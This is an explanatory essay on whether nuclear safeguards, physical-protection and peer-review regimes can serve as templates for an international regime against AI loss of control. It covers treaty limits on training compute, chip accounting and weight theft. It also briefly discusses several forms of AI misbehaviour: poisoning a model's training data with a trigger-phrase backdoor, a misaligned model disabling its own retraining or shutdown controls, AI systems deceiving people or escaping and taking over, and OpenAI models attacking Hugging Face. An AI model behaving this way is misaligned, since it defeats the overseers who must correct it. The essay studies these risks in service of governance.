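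The two countries would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The main limits apply to the total calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques |
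| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing instead. Exceptions are possible for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to argue about what the developer intended.

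The limits depend on accounting for AI chips, which take the place of uranium and plutonium. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. It would register the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and supervise the destruction of old ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that size by accident. A cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level.

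Counting chips is not enough, because a chip that runs an approved chatbot can also help train a forbidden model, and a camera can confirm only that the chip is still there. The draft therefore adds measurements of power use and network traffic, and lets inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Slow cables between chips could also prevent training while still allowing finished models to run, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections.

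An existing model could itself do research towards a more powerful one, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would find this much harder to detect than training. In August 2025 they doubted that existing models could contribute enough to matter much, but that judgement has to be revisited with each new generation.

The draft also goes well beyond nuclear safeguards by restricting research. The physics of a bomb does not change from year to year, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years a developer could achieve with 10²² FLOP what had previously taken 10²⁴, without needing approval. The draft would therefore ban or monitor research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview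 researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. They would probably notice a large secret laboratory, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The draft addresses the Iraqi problem with challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The draft also protects whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them asylum. If inspectors or spies found a violation, the other parties could use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then take stronger steps to disrupt the project. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

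The United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness in the draft. Every such inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, and those two countries are initially its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Each government would still have its satellites, spies and informants, and could treat a veto as evidence of guilt. But a suspicious government might then have to choose between living with its doubts and acting on evidence it could not confirm.

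### How far a covert project could get

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario and policy proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes a different approach to cheating. Six researchers wrote it, including the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Development continues slowly and under inspection, and developers publish all their AI research.

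The plan allows for a government that hides as many chips as it can. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, summarised the analysis in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips sit in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and investigators could trace most of the rest through sales records. The team estimates that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country used the missing 1.5% to build a military AI, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore aims to finish its work within about a decade. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of a podcast about the plan, similarly say that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

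The 1.5% estimate may be optimistic. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that the plan expects to remain hidden. The two figures measure different things, because foreign intelligence services may know about the data centre where a smuggled chip is used. But the smuggling shows how easily chips can end up somewhere other than where sales records place them. The plan's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains uncertain.

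On Epoch AI's figures, even 1.5% would have equalled about 330,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If a government could run that many chips together as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for a cluster of 16, it would take less than an hour to reach the level at which their ban on training applies. Finding nearly all the chips would therefore not be enough to enforce a limit that low. The searchers would have to find almost every large hidden cluster, or rivals would have to ensure that whatever a cheating government could do with the remaining chips was not worth the risk.

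Plan A relies mostly on the second method. Inspected developers keep improving their models, so a hidden project has to catch up with developers who are still advancing, which limits the gain from cheating (the G in the formula). Under a complete halt, those developers stop advancing, and a small secret project may eventually pass everyone else. Scher and colleagues' research ban would slow that project too, as long as the people working on it obeyed the ban or had little success.

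Publishing research can also help covert projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a breakthrough that lets AI systems learn from small amounts of data while they work. Every developer in the world would soon hear of it, which would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The hidden team would have fewer chips than its rivals, but it could use the same ideas without waiting for a safety review.

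### Why a frightened government might still cheat

People who hold the accident view object that a government signing such a treaty presumably believes advanced AI might kill everyone, including its own citizens. A government that believes this would have no reason to build such AI in secret, so it would not need foreign inspectors to stop it.

Supporters of the diversion view reply that few governments will be that certain. Even experts' estimates of the danger differ widely, and a government may sign because it is worried, because its allies insist or because it is behind and would welcome a pause. Fear also tends to lower the gain from cheating without removing it. If fear cut the value of a secret lead from 1,000 to 100 and the penalty were 40, the chance of detection would still have to exceed 71% to deter cheating. A government that feared AI more might want a lower limit and still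 see an advantage in going slightly over it.

Governments cannot see how much another government fears AI misalignment, and leaders and their views change. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last for decades if necessary, which would mean through several US presidencies. A successor who thought the danger was exaggerated would inherit the chips and the engineers, and might change the policy without announcing it.

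The objection has some force. A leader who is convinced of the danger will not cheat even if detection is unlikely, so shared fear could make imperfect inspections good enough. Inspections would also help that leader, who otherwise has no way to prove restraint to a suspicious rival. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, presents verification as a way for countries to pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are keeping them.

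## The view that it resembles theft and sabotage

People who liken loss of control to theft or sabotage trust the owner, as nuclear peer reviewers do, but they also assume an adversary who wants to steal an AI model or tamper with its training. That adversary would harm the developer, its host state and other countries, so all of them have reason to work together.

On this view, AI developers cannot be as open with one another as reactor operators, who can describe a faulty valve to help others avoid an accident. Describing a weakness in a security system may help someone exploit it.

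### What states owe one another

The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect in 1987. According to the IAEA, it is the only binding international agreement on physically protecting nuclear material, but its protection rules at first covered only material in international transport. In 2005 the parties agreed to extend them to nuclear plants and to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home. This Amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, after two-thirds of the parties had approved it.

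The UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009) says that responsibility for protection within a country "rests entirely with that State". It lists twelve principles, which states must apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Each state must license and inspect its own sites, penalise operators that break the rules, and keep its regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. It must also keep secret any details that could help an attacker.

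Under the Convention, states owe one another much less. A state that loses nuclear material must tell the countries it thinks are concerned, and after sabotage it must warn those that radiation is likely to reach. If it learns of a credible threat to a foreign plant, it must take steps to warn that country too. The parties must also make theft and sabotage crimes, and none may refuse extradition on the ground that the crime was political. But no state has to reveal anything that would endanger its security, and the Convention does not cover material for military use.

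For practical advice, governments turn to the IAEA document INFCIRC/225. The agency published the current version in 2011 and is now revising it, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. INFCIRC/225 is not binding, but some supplier countries write it into their contracts with buyers, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry. Similarly, under the US export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security standards*, officials decide whether a buyer's country protects nuclear material well enough, using written assurances from its government and information from visits. Buyers want the uranium, so sellers can learn something about their defences.

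### The attacker a site must withstand

A government works out who might attack its nuclear sites, then writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attacker that a site must be able to withstand, including the number of people, their weapons and skills, and any help from inside. The operator plans its defences against that attacker. The American version for power plants is secret, since an attacker who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring more.

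NTI wants every nuclear power plant and every store of the most dangerous material to prepare for at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders split into more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together. It also wants them to prepare for drones, cyberattacks and plausible methods that nobody has used yet.

A site relies on sensors to detect outsiders, barriers to delay them and guards to stop them. Suppose that intruders need ten minutes after the first alarm to reach the material, and that guards need six minutes to arrive. The guards get there with four minutes to spare, but if they first spend five minutes deciding whether the alarm is false, they arrive a minute too late. A thick wall without a sensor gives them no extra time, because they respond only after somebody notices the intruders.

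Insiders can bypass most of these defences. NTI says that nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage for which details are known involved at least one insider. The usual remedy is the two-person rule, under which nobody may enter certain areas or do certain jobs alone, and each person must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. The rule fails if the two conspire or if one stops paying attention.

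### Sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the oil from the steam turbine. The valve was there so that staff could empty the oil into a reserve tank during a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The loss of oil seriously damaged the turbine, which is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor shut down.

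The Doel 4 shutdown could easily have passed for an accident. Initial inspections suggested that a worker had probably left a valve open, but Belgium's nuclear regulator soon suspected "voluntary manual intervention", according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*. The regulator also said that the incident had not endangered workers or the public. Electrabel, the operator, said that no outsiders had entered the plant but would not say whether an employee could have done it, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). The saboteur was presumably an insider, but this has not been proved, and investigators closed the case after seven years without finding the culprit.

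Electrabel clearly did not want this to happen. VRT NWS reported that repairs would cost an estimated €30 million, and Power Engineering put the possible loss of income at €40 million a month. The company later planned to restart the reactor on 21 December, after four and a half months. At that rate, the shutdown would have cost it about €180 million in income.

Even so, the stronger precautions came afterwards. World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward* reported that Electrabel had to introduce extra measures, under the regulator's supervision, before restarting the plant. The regulator also announced stricter rules for the country's other nuclear plants, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. NTI adds that Belgium expanded surveillance and required two or even three people to be present in more situations.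 The investigation also found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. This showed that the plant's vetting had missed people it was meant to catch, though it did not solve the case.

### The intrusion at Y-12

Two years before the sabotage at Doel, three peace activists broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States keeps highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. One of them, Megan Rice, was an 82-year-old nun. They cut through the fences before dawn on 28 July 2012 and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on its outer wall, splashed it with human blood and struck it with hammers, but did not get inside.

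The US Energy Department's inspector general found that an important security camera had been out of order for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, and frequent false alarms had made staff less alert. Federal officials there knew repairs were overdue but believed they should leave such matters to the contractors who ran and guarded the site.

A month later, a federal inspector found in a patrol vehicle the questions and answers for an upcoming test of the guards' knowledge. The contractors had received the test in advance to check it for accuracy, and copies had reached people due to take it. The guard company denied that anyone had meant to cheat. In 2004 the inspector general had reported a similar problem, after guards at Y-12 saw computer simulations of the planned attacks before a mock battle.

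The government and its contractors all wanted to keep the uranium safe, but the contractors also wanted good results in tests that affected their reputation and fees. So even if an owner sincerely fears theft, its staff may not be honest with an examiner. AI developers might also be dishonest with examiners if a poor result in a security test could delay a profitable model.

The Convention would not have covered Y-12 even if the Amendment had already been in force, because the site's uranium is for weapons. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not cover a model that a developer trains for its country's armed forces.

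### Stealing and sabotaging AI models

The most valuable thing a thief can take from an AI developer is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode its abilities. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its restrictions. If the developer later discovers a fault in the model, it cannot correct the stolen copy or switch it off. If the model is misaligned, the only people able to restrain it may be thieves who do not know about the misalignment.

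Weights are also harder to recover than uranium. When uranium is stolen, a careful count can reveal the loss, and the Convention requires states to help one another get it back. A thief can steal weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, and police who seize one copy cannot know whether there are others.

The size of a model's weights gives defenders some time. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from its secure computers to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to send the file out. Like the delay from a fence, this helps only if somebody notices the theft before the transfer ends.

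Thieves can target algorithmic secrets, a developer's unpublished methods for building better models, as well as weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) distinguishes the two. An employee can take some of these secrets by remembering them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it appear that he was at work. An American jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

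The plan in AI 2040 would publish all AI research. This would let governments see what developers are doing, but supporters of the security view would see it as giving thieves the research they want. They prefer secrecy, which makes theft harder but also makes it harder for one country to know whether another is taking dangerous risks.

Sabotage is closer to misalignment than theft is. A saboteur could plant material in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The effect was harmless and the largest model was small by current standards, so the experiment does not prove that anyone could plant a dangerous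 aim in a frontier model. But if someone did, engineers might mistake the result for an ordinary training failure, just as the first inspectors at Doel could mistake sabotage for a worker's error. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2025, argues that sabotage could lead to catastrophe even if nobody steals anything.

### Security levels for AI developers

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed something like a set of design basis threats for AI in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defined five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

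| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 experts, one year, up to $10 million |
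| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report also listed urgent steps that developers could mostly complete within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few well-guarded systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND found that frontier developers had not fully carried out these steps at the time. NTI similarly wants countries to store weapons-usable nuclear material in as few places as possible, because guarding fewer sites costs less and gives thieves fewer chances.

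Some developers have since adopted parts of the scheme. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection at about RAND's level 4 for any model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. It added that such protection would help society only if other developers did the same. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on the flow of outgoing data.

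AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, objected that Anthropic's standard exempted insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. Many employees may fall into that group, and an outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts gains the same access. The website also pointed out that Anthropic had promised to protect more advanced models against states but had not yet said how. In nuclear terms, the company had written its own design basis threat and left out some insiders, the type of attacker responsible for most known cases.

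RAND's highest security level is still a goal, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* Nevo proposes a national American programme to reach it. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, and would protect models against sabotage as well as theft. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that developers are far from being able to keep out state attackers, and that getting there would greatly slow research, including safety research.

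A developer may protect itself too little even though it would be the victim, because most of the harm from a theft could fall on others. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer 10 and everyone else 90, and that better security would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5% at a cost of 5. The developer's expected loss would fall by only 1.5, so it would save money by doing nothing. The expected loss to everyone together, including the developer, would fall by 15, three times what the security costs. The developer and the public both want to prevent the theft, but the developer would buy the better security only if a regulator required it or a subsidy helped pay for it.

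Anthropic's head, Amodei, now favours legally requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights, hire people to try to break in, and work with the government against major attackers (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). He mainly follows the example of aviation for now, although he thinks AI may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". He also proposes that outside experts test models for loss of control, separately from the security rules. This separation makes sense because a developer could prevent theft and still train a model that escapes.

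OpenAI's July incident involved no thief or saboteur. To cover such cases, supporters of the security view have to treat the AI system itself as a possible insider threat. Otherwise, their approach covers theft and sabotage but omits the route to loss of control that worries most researchers.

### When the neighbour is the thief

A country usually gains nothing when someone robs its neighbour's nuclear plant. AI is different because the attackers in the last two rows of RAND's table work for states, and the most capable of them work for the countries that would have to sign a treaty. A state that is behind in AI might gain a great deal from stealing the leader's model, so it would not welcome better security for that model, even if it said publicly that it did.

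States still share an interest in stopping terrorists, criminals and saboteurs whom no state controls. The United States and China would both be worse off if a criminal group obtained a model that could help make a biological weapon. They could therefore agree to secure their own models and to warn each other if one goes missing. They would find it much harder to agree on how to check compliance.

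The nuclear version of such a check is a mission by the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995. A government invites a team of foreign experts and chooses what they examine, such as national law, plant protection, transport security and computer security. The team compares what it finds with the Convention and IAEA guidance, according to *IAEA International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions*, a page from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. It advises the government in confidence and returns to check on progress only if the government asks.

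More than 60 countries have hosted missions, and the hundredth took place in Zambia in 2023, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). Both the United States and China have invited teams. A database lets officials from other countries read about more than 500 good practices that the teams have found, but only with the host's permission. Officials can't use it to look up another country's weak points because it contains only positive observations.

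Governments are not required to invite a team. NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested a mission in the previous five years. It wants governments to publish more about their rules, budgets and how well their sites perform, without details that would help an attacker. Even then, each state would decide whether its security was good enough.

An AI agreement like this would be easy to sign, since governments would keep their secrets and no foreigner could demand entry. A developer might well improve its defences after a visit from experts it trusted. But a rival government would learn little more than that the visit had taken place. If it feared that careless security in the other country could let a dangerous model out, it would still have to rely on that country's word or on its own spies, whom the developer's security may be designed to keep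 out.

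## The view that no nuclear template fits

Sceptics doubt that any of these regimes suits AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House, that the technologies are too different. Klyman and Piliero reached a similar conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as did Horowitz and Kahn (2025) in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published on the website AI Frontiers. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gathered more than 60 specialists to discuss the comparison. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the specialists found the comparison informative but doubted that governments could create an AI version of the non-proliferation system.

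Most of these critics were thinking of an "IAEA for AI," so they mainly criticized the comparison with nuclear safeguards. Several of their arguments also weaken the comparisons with accidents and theft.

### Nothing like uranium to count

Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis point out that these materials have measurable signatures and that routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, so it leaves no comparable physical traces for inspectors to find.

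Supporters of the diversion view would count chips instead, and the sceptics partly agree. Klyman and Piliero accept that developers cannot train advanced models without advanced chips, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But Horowitz and Kahn think control over chips will not last. They compare the non-proliferation regime to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. One Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, but Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up.

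Ankit Panda makes a more basic objection in his paper for the roundtable. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA could define a "significant quantity" in advance. Nobody can do the same for computing, because how dangerous a model is also depends on its data, design and training methods. Negotiators would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing as training methods improve, and each reduction would reopen the argument about what is dangerous.

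This weakens the comparison with diversion but doesn't defeat it. Baker's 2023 study of arms control, which Hatz reviews, found that inspecting AI hardware could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if governments developed the methods early enough. Counting chips would help as long as the most dangerous models need the largest data centres, but it would do nothing about a model whose weights someone has already published.

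### No agreed safe design

Nuclear reviewers can check a plant against settled engineering. They know how a chain reaction works and can calculate what will happen if a pump fails. AI reviewers have no comparable theory, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that the science of evaluating frontier models was still young.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty against superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2026) observes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that even Chernobyl's engineers had a written theory of why their reactor should not explode. A reader commenting online added that at least two people had separately worked out, in classified reports, how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered the repair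 too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system did not display a figure the operators needed to do so.

If that account is right, the theory did not save the plant, but a reviewer who had read the reports and looked at the controls could have found the problem. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for a frontier AI model, so peer reviewers don't have that knowledge to pass on.

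Reviews could encourage AI developers to take care. Panda argues that, for AI, an organisation's habits matter as well as its technical safeguards, because misperception, poor communication and failures within organisations caused some of the worst moments of the nuclear age. Reviewers who examined a developer's habits could catch carelessness, but a developer could pass such a review and still lose control of its model.

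### Private companies and shared models

Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Safeguards begin with a government declaring what it has, but a government may not know what a company on its territory is training, so its declaration could be honest but wrong. Under the security regime, the host state would have to rely on the company to protect a model that the state had no part in building.

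Private ownership does the least to weaken the comparison with accidents. Many of the American utilities that founded INPO were private companies, and they reviewed one another without waiting for a treaty. Klyman and Piliero also suggest dealing with private developers as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does. It makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise them. A similar rule for AI would require stronger national regulation. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks.

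The critics also say nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, and AI does not. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. But Klyman and Piliero note that the same AI model could help a chemist find a new drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between peaceful and military nuclear activity is less clear than this view suggests. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich draws on her history of the IAEA to argue that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. Governments had to negotiate it, and they settled for instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. They could negotiate a line for AI too. The draft treaty against superintelligence mostly avoids the problem by limiting the size of training runs.

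However, a negotiated line does not solve the problem of military exemptions, which affects all three templates. The nuclear regimes can exempt the recognised nuclear powers' weapons because warhead factories and power stations are separate sites.

If an AI treaty exempted military systems, a developer could remove its most capable model from inspection by signing a defence contract for it, while selling the same model to the public. Without an exemption, governments would have to let foreigners examine systems that their armed forces use. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar inspections for certain missiles, but only after decades of negotiation.

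### An accident that nobody survives

Nuclear operators set up peer review after their industry survived Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the worst loss of control over AI might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two American missions to Mars, including the Viking 1 lander. In November 1982, engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link the engineers had planned to use to repair mistakes. Similarly, a developer may plan to retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves, but a misaligned model might disable those controls.

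Yudkowsky argues that developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that are too weak to take over, and that a system strong enough to do so will be in a different situation, so the experiments can't show whether it can be trusted. Engineers had a similar problem with the Mars Observer, which disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce those months.

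Others are more hopeful. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines the critical moment as the point when AI systems could take over if they tried. Before then, developers can learn from smaller failures, perhaps by catching a system in a failed attempt. People have sometimes done hard things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. Sam Marks, an AI researcher quoted in the *Irretrievability* discussion, expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

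Several participants in that discussion concluded that both sides accept that developers will learn something but disagree about whether they will learn enough. If a training method has twenty faults and eighteen of them show up in weaker models, engineers who investigate every incident could fix all eighteen. Their safety record would then look excellent, but the other two would appear only in a model capable of taking over.

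How much people can learn also depends on how they would lose control. If one system could take over alone, one hidden fault might be enough to cause this. Carlsmith contrasts this with a slower danger, in which many systems escape separately over a long period. People might notice and correct the early escapes before too many systems had escaped to control. Loss of control would then be much more like a series of reactor accidents, each harmful but limited. Carlsmith therefore wants to ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over, though he thinks this would be harder to ensure for a group of systems acting together.

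Smaller incidents help only if somebody acts on them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report, protect the staff who raise them, and use the reports to update their tests and rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to copy aviation, where independent investigators study failures and reporting is separate from legal liability. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that merely collecting reports does not reduce risk.

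The American nuclear industry did not act on the warning from Davis-Besse and changed only after Three Mile Island. People may be ignoring the warning from AI too. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its power obvious to everyone. If so, developers could receive many warnings without a shock like the one that finally made the utilities act. Even a shock would not guarantee a quick response. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority.

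### Do incentives matter more than physics?

Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that it is about incentives rather than physics. On this view, a technical difference matters only if it changes what each party wants or what others can see. Hatz argues more modestly that nuclear history can supply useful warnings even where nuclear institutions do not fit. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A Chinese government might object to an AI treaty for the same reason, whether or not AI involves a material that inspectors can count as they count uranium.

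The reply about incentives answers some of the sceptics' objections. Horowitz and Kahn emphasise that AI is not a weapon. Power reactors aren't weapons either, but they still need safety reviews, guards and safeguards. In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. But governments that doubt the danger have more reason to break a limit, which makes inspection more necessary.

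Other differences do change what governments want. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn, so most countries can manage without it. A country that gave up the most capable AI models might fall behind in almost every industry. A limit on AI is therefore harder to accept than the promise not to build nuclear weapons, and more tempting to break.

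Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. A government that slightly exceeded a limit on AI might therefore gain only a slight advantage, which would reduce the temptation to do so. The two concede that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. That exception matters because a treaty against loss of control would mainly concern such systems.

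The reply fails for accidents that leave no chance to try again. A treaty could give every party a reason to comply and let inspectors see everything, yet still fail because nobody knew how to control the AI system. Nuclear regimes improved after failures, as in Iraq and at Doel. An AI regime might have to begin at a standard that nuclear regimes took decades to reach.

The sceptics' alternatives have the same difficulty. Afina and Lewis prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies sell them, together with an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. But a model can escape during testing, before anyone applies to release it, and the climate panel assesses evidence without restraining anyone. Klyman and Piliero's example, the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, is more promising. It restricts how ships behave rather than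 what they can do, and requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest adapting it so that governments give notice of large training runs and dangerous AI incidents, though rival governments would still have to decide whether to believe one that reported none.

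## Whether rivals who all fear loss of control would act alike

The accident view and the diversion view both assume that no developer wants to lose control of its AI, but they differ on what a developer would give up to prevent it. A developer can fear losing control and still put off precautions, just as a householder can dread a fire and put off replacing the smoke alarm battery. The developer may have a stronger reason to delay, since taking precautions could mean losing its lead over a rival.

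### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose that two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and that both would count a disaster as a loss of 100 units. The chance of a disaster is 1% if both are careful, 10% if only one is fast and 12% if both are fast. A developer that is fast while its rival is careful gains g units from taking the lead, and the rival loses g units. If both make the same choice, neither takes the lead.

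The first table gives what one developer can expect on average.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | −1 | −10 − g |
| Developer is fast | g − 10 | −12 |

If the rival is careful, going fast raises the developer's expected loss from a disaster from 1 to 10, so the developer stays careful as long as g is below 9. If the rival is already fast, the danger is 10% even if the developer is careful, and going fast adds only two points, so the developer stays careful only if g is below 2. The second table shows the results for three values of g.

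| Value of g | Careful, rival careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −9 | −11 | −12 | Careful, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −15 | −12 | The same as the rival |
| 20 | −1 | 10 | −30 | −12 | Fast, whatever the rival does |

When g is below 2, the comparison to a reactor accident fits. Two developers who know these numbers will be careful without a treaty. A developer that rushes anyway has misjudged the danger, and expert advice can correct that mistake.

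When g is between 2 and 9, each developer wants to be careful if the other is, but fears being the only careful one. A developer will be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival is careful exceeds (g − 2) ÷ 7, which is 43% when g is 5 and 86% when g is 8. Reassurance is enough for both to be careful, and it should be fairly easy to arrange, because a careful developer has good reason to let its rival see that it is careful.

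When g is above 9, each developer is tempted to be fast even if it is certain that the other is careful. Both end up with −12, although both would prefer −1. A treaty then needs verification and penalties. When g is 20, an expected penalty of more than 11 would keep a developer careful if it trusted its rival, and a penalty of more than 18 would keep it careful even without that trust. The size of the actual penalty needed depends on the chance of detection, as in the deterrence condition for diversion.

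The developers in all three rows fear the disaster equally, so their fear alone doesn't show which template applies. How much they fear it relative to the prize does matter. If each developer lost 1,000 instead of 100 in a disaster, the thresholds would rise from 2 and 9 to 20 and 90.

It also matters how much danger a developer's own speed adds. If a second fast developer added no danger, the lower threshold would fall to zero, and nobody would stay careful next to a fast rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to build AI that matches human abilities. A catastrophe that would hit every competitor equally cancels out of each one's decision whether to move first, so fear of it does not slow them down.

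Researchers disagree about which row describes the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some earlier work described a "trust dilemma" (like the middle row) rather than a prisoner's dilemma (like the last row). On that account, racing raises the risk of both war and loss of control so much that restraint is the only sound strategy.

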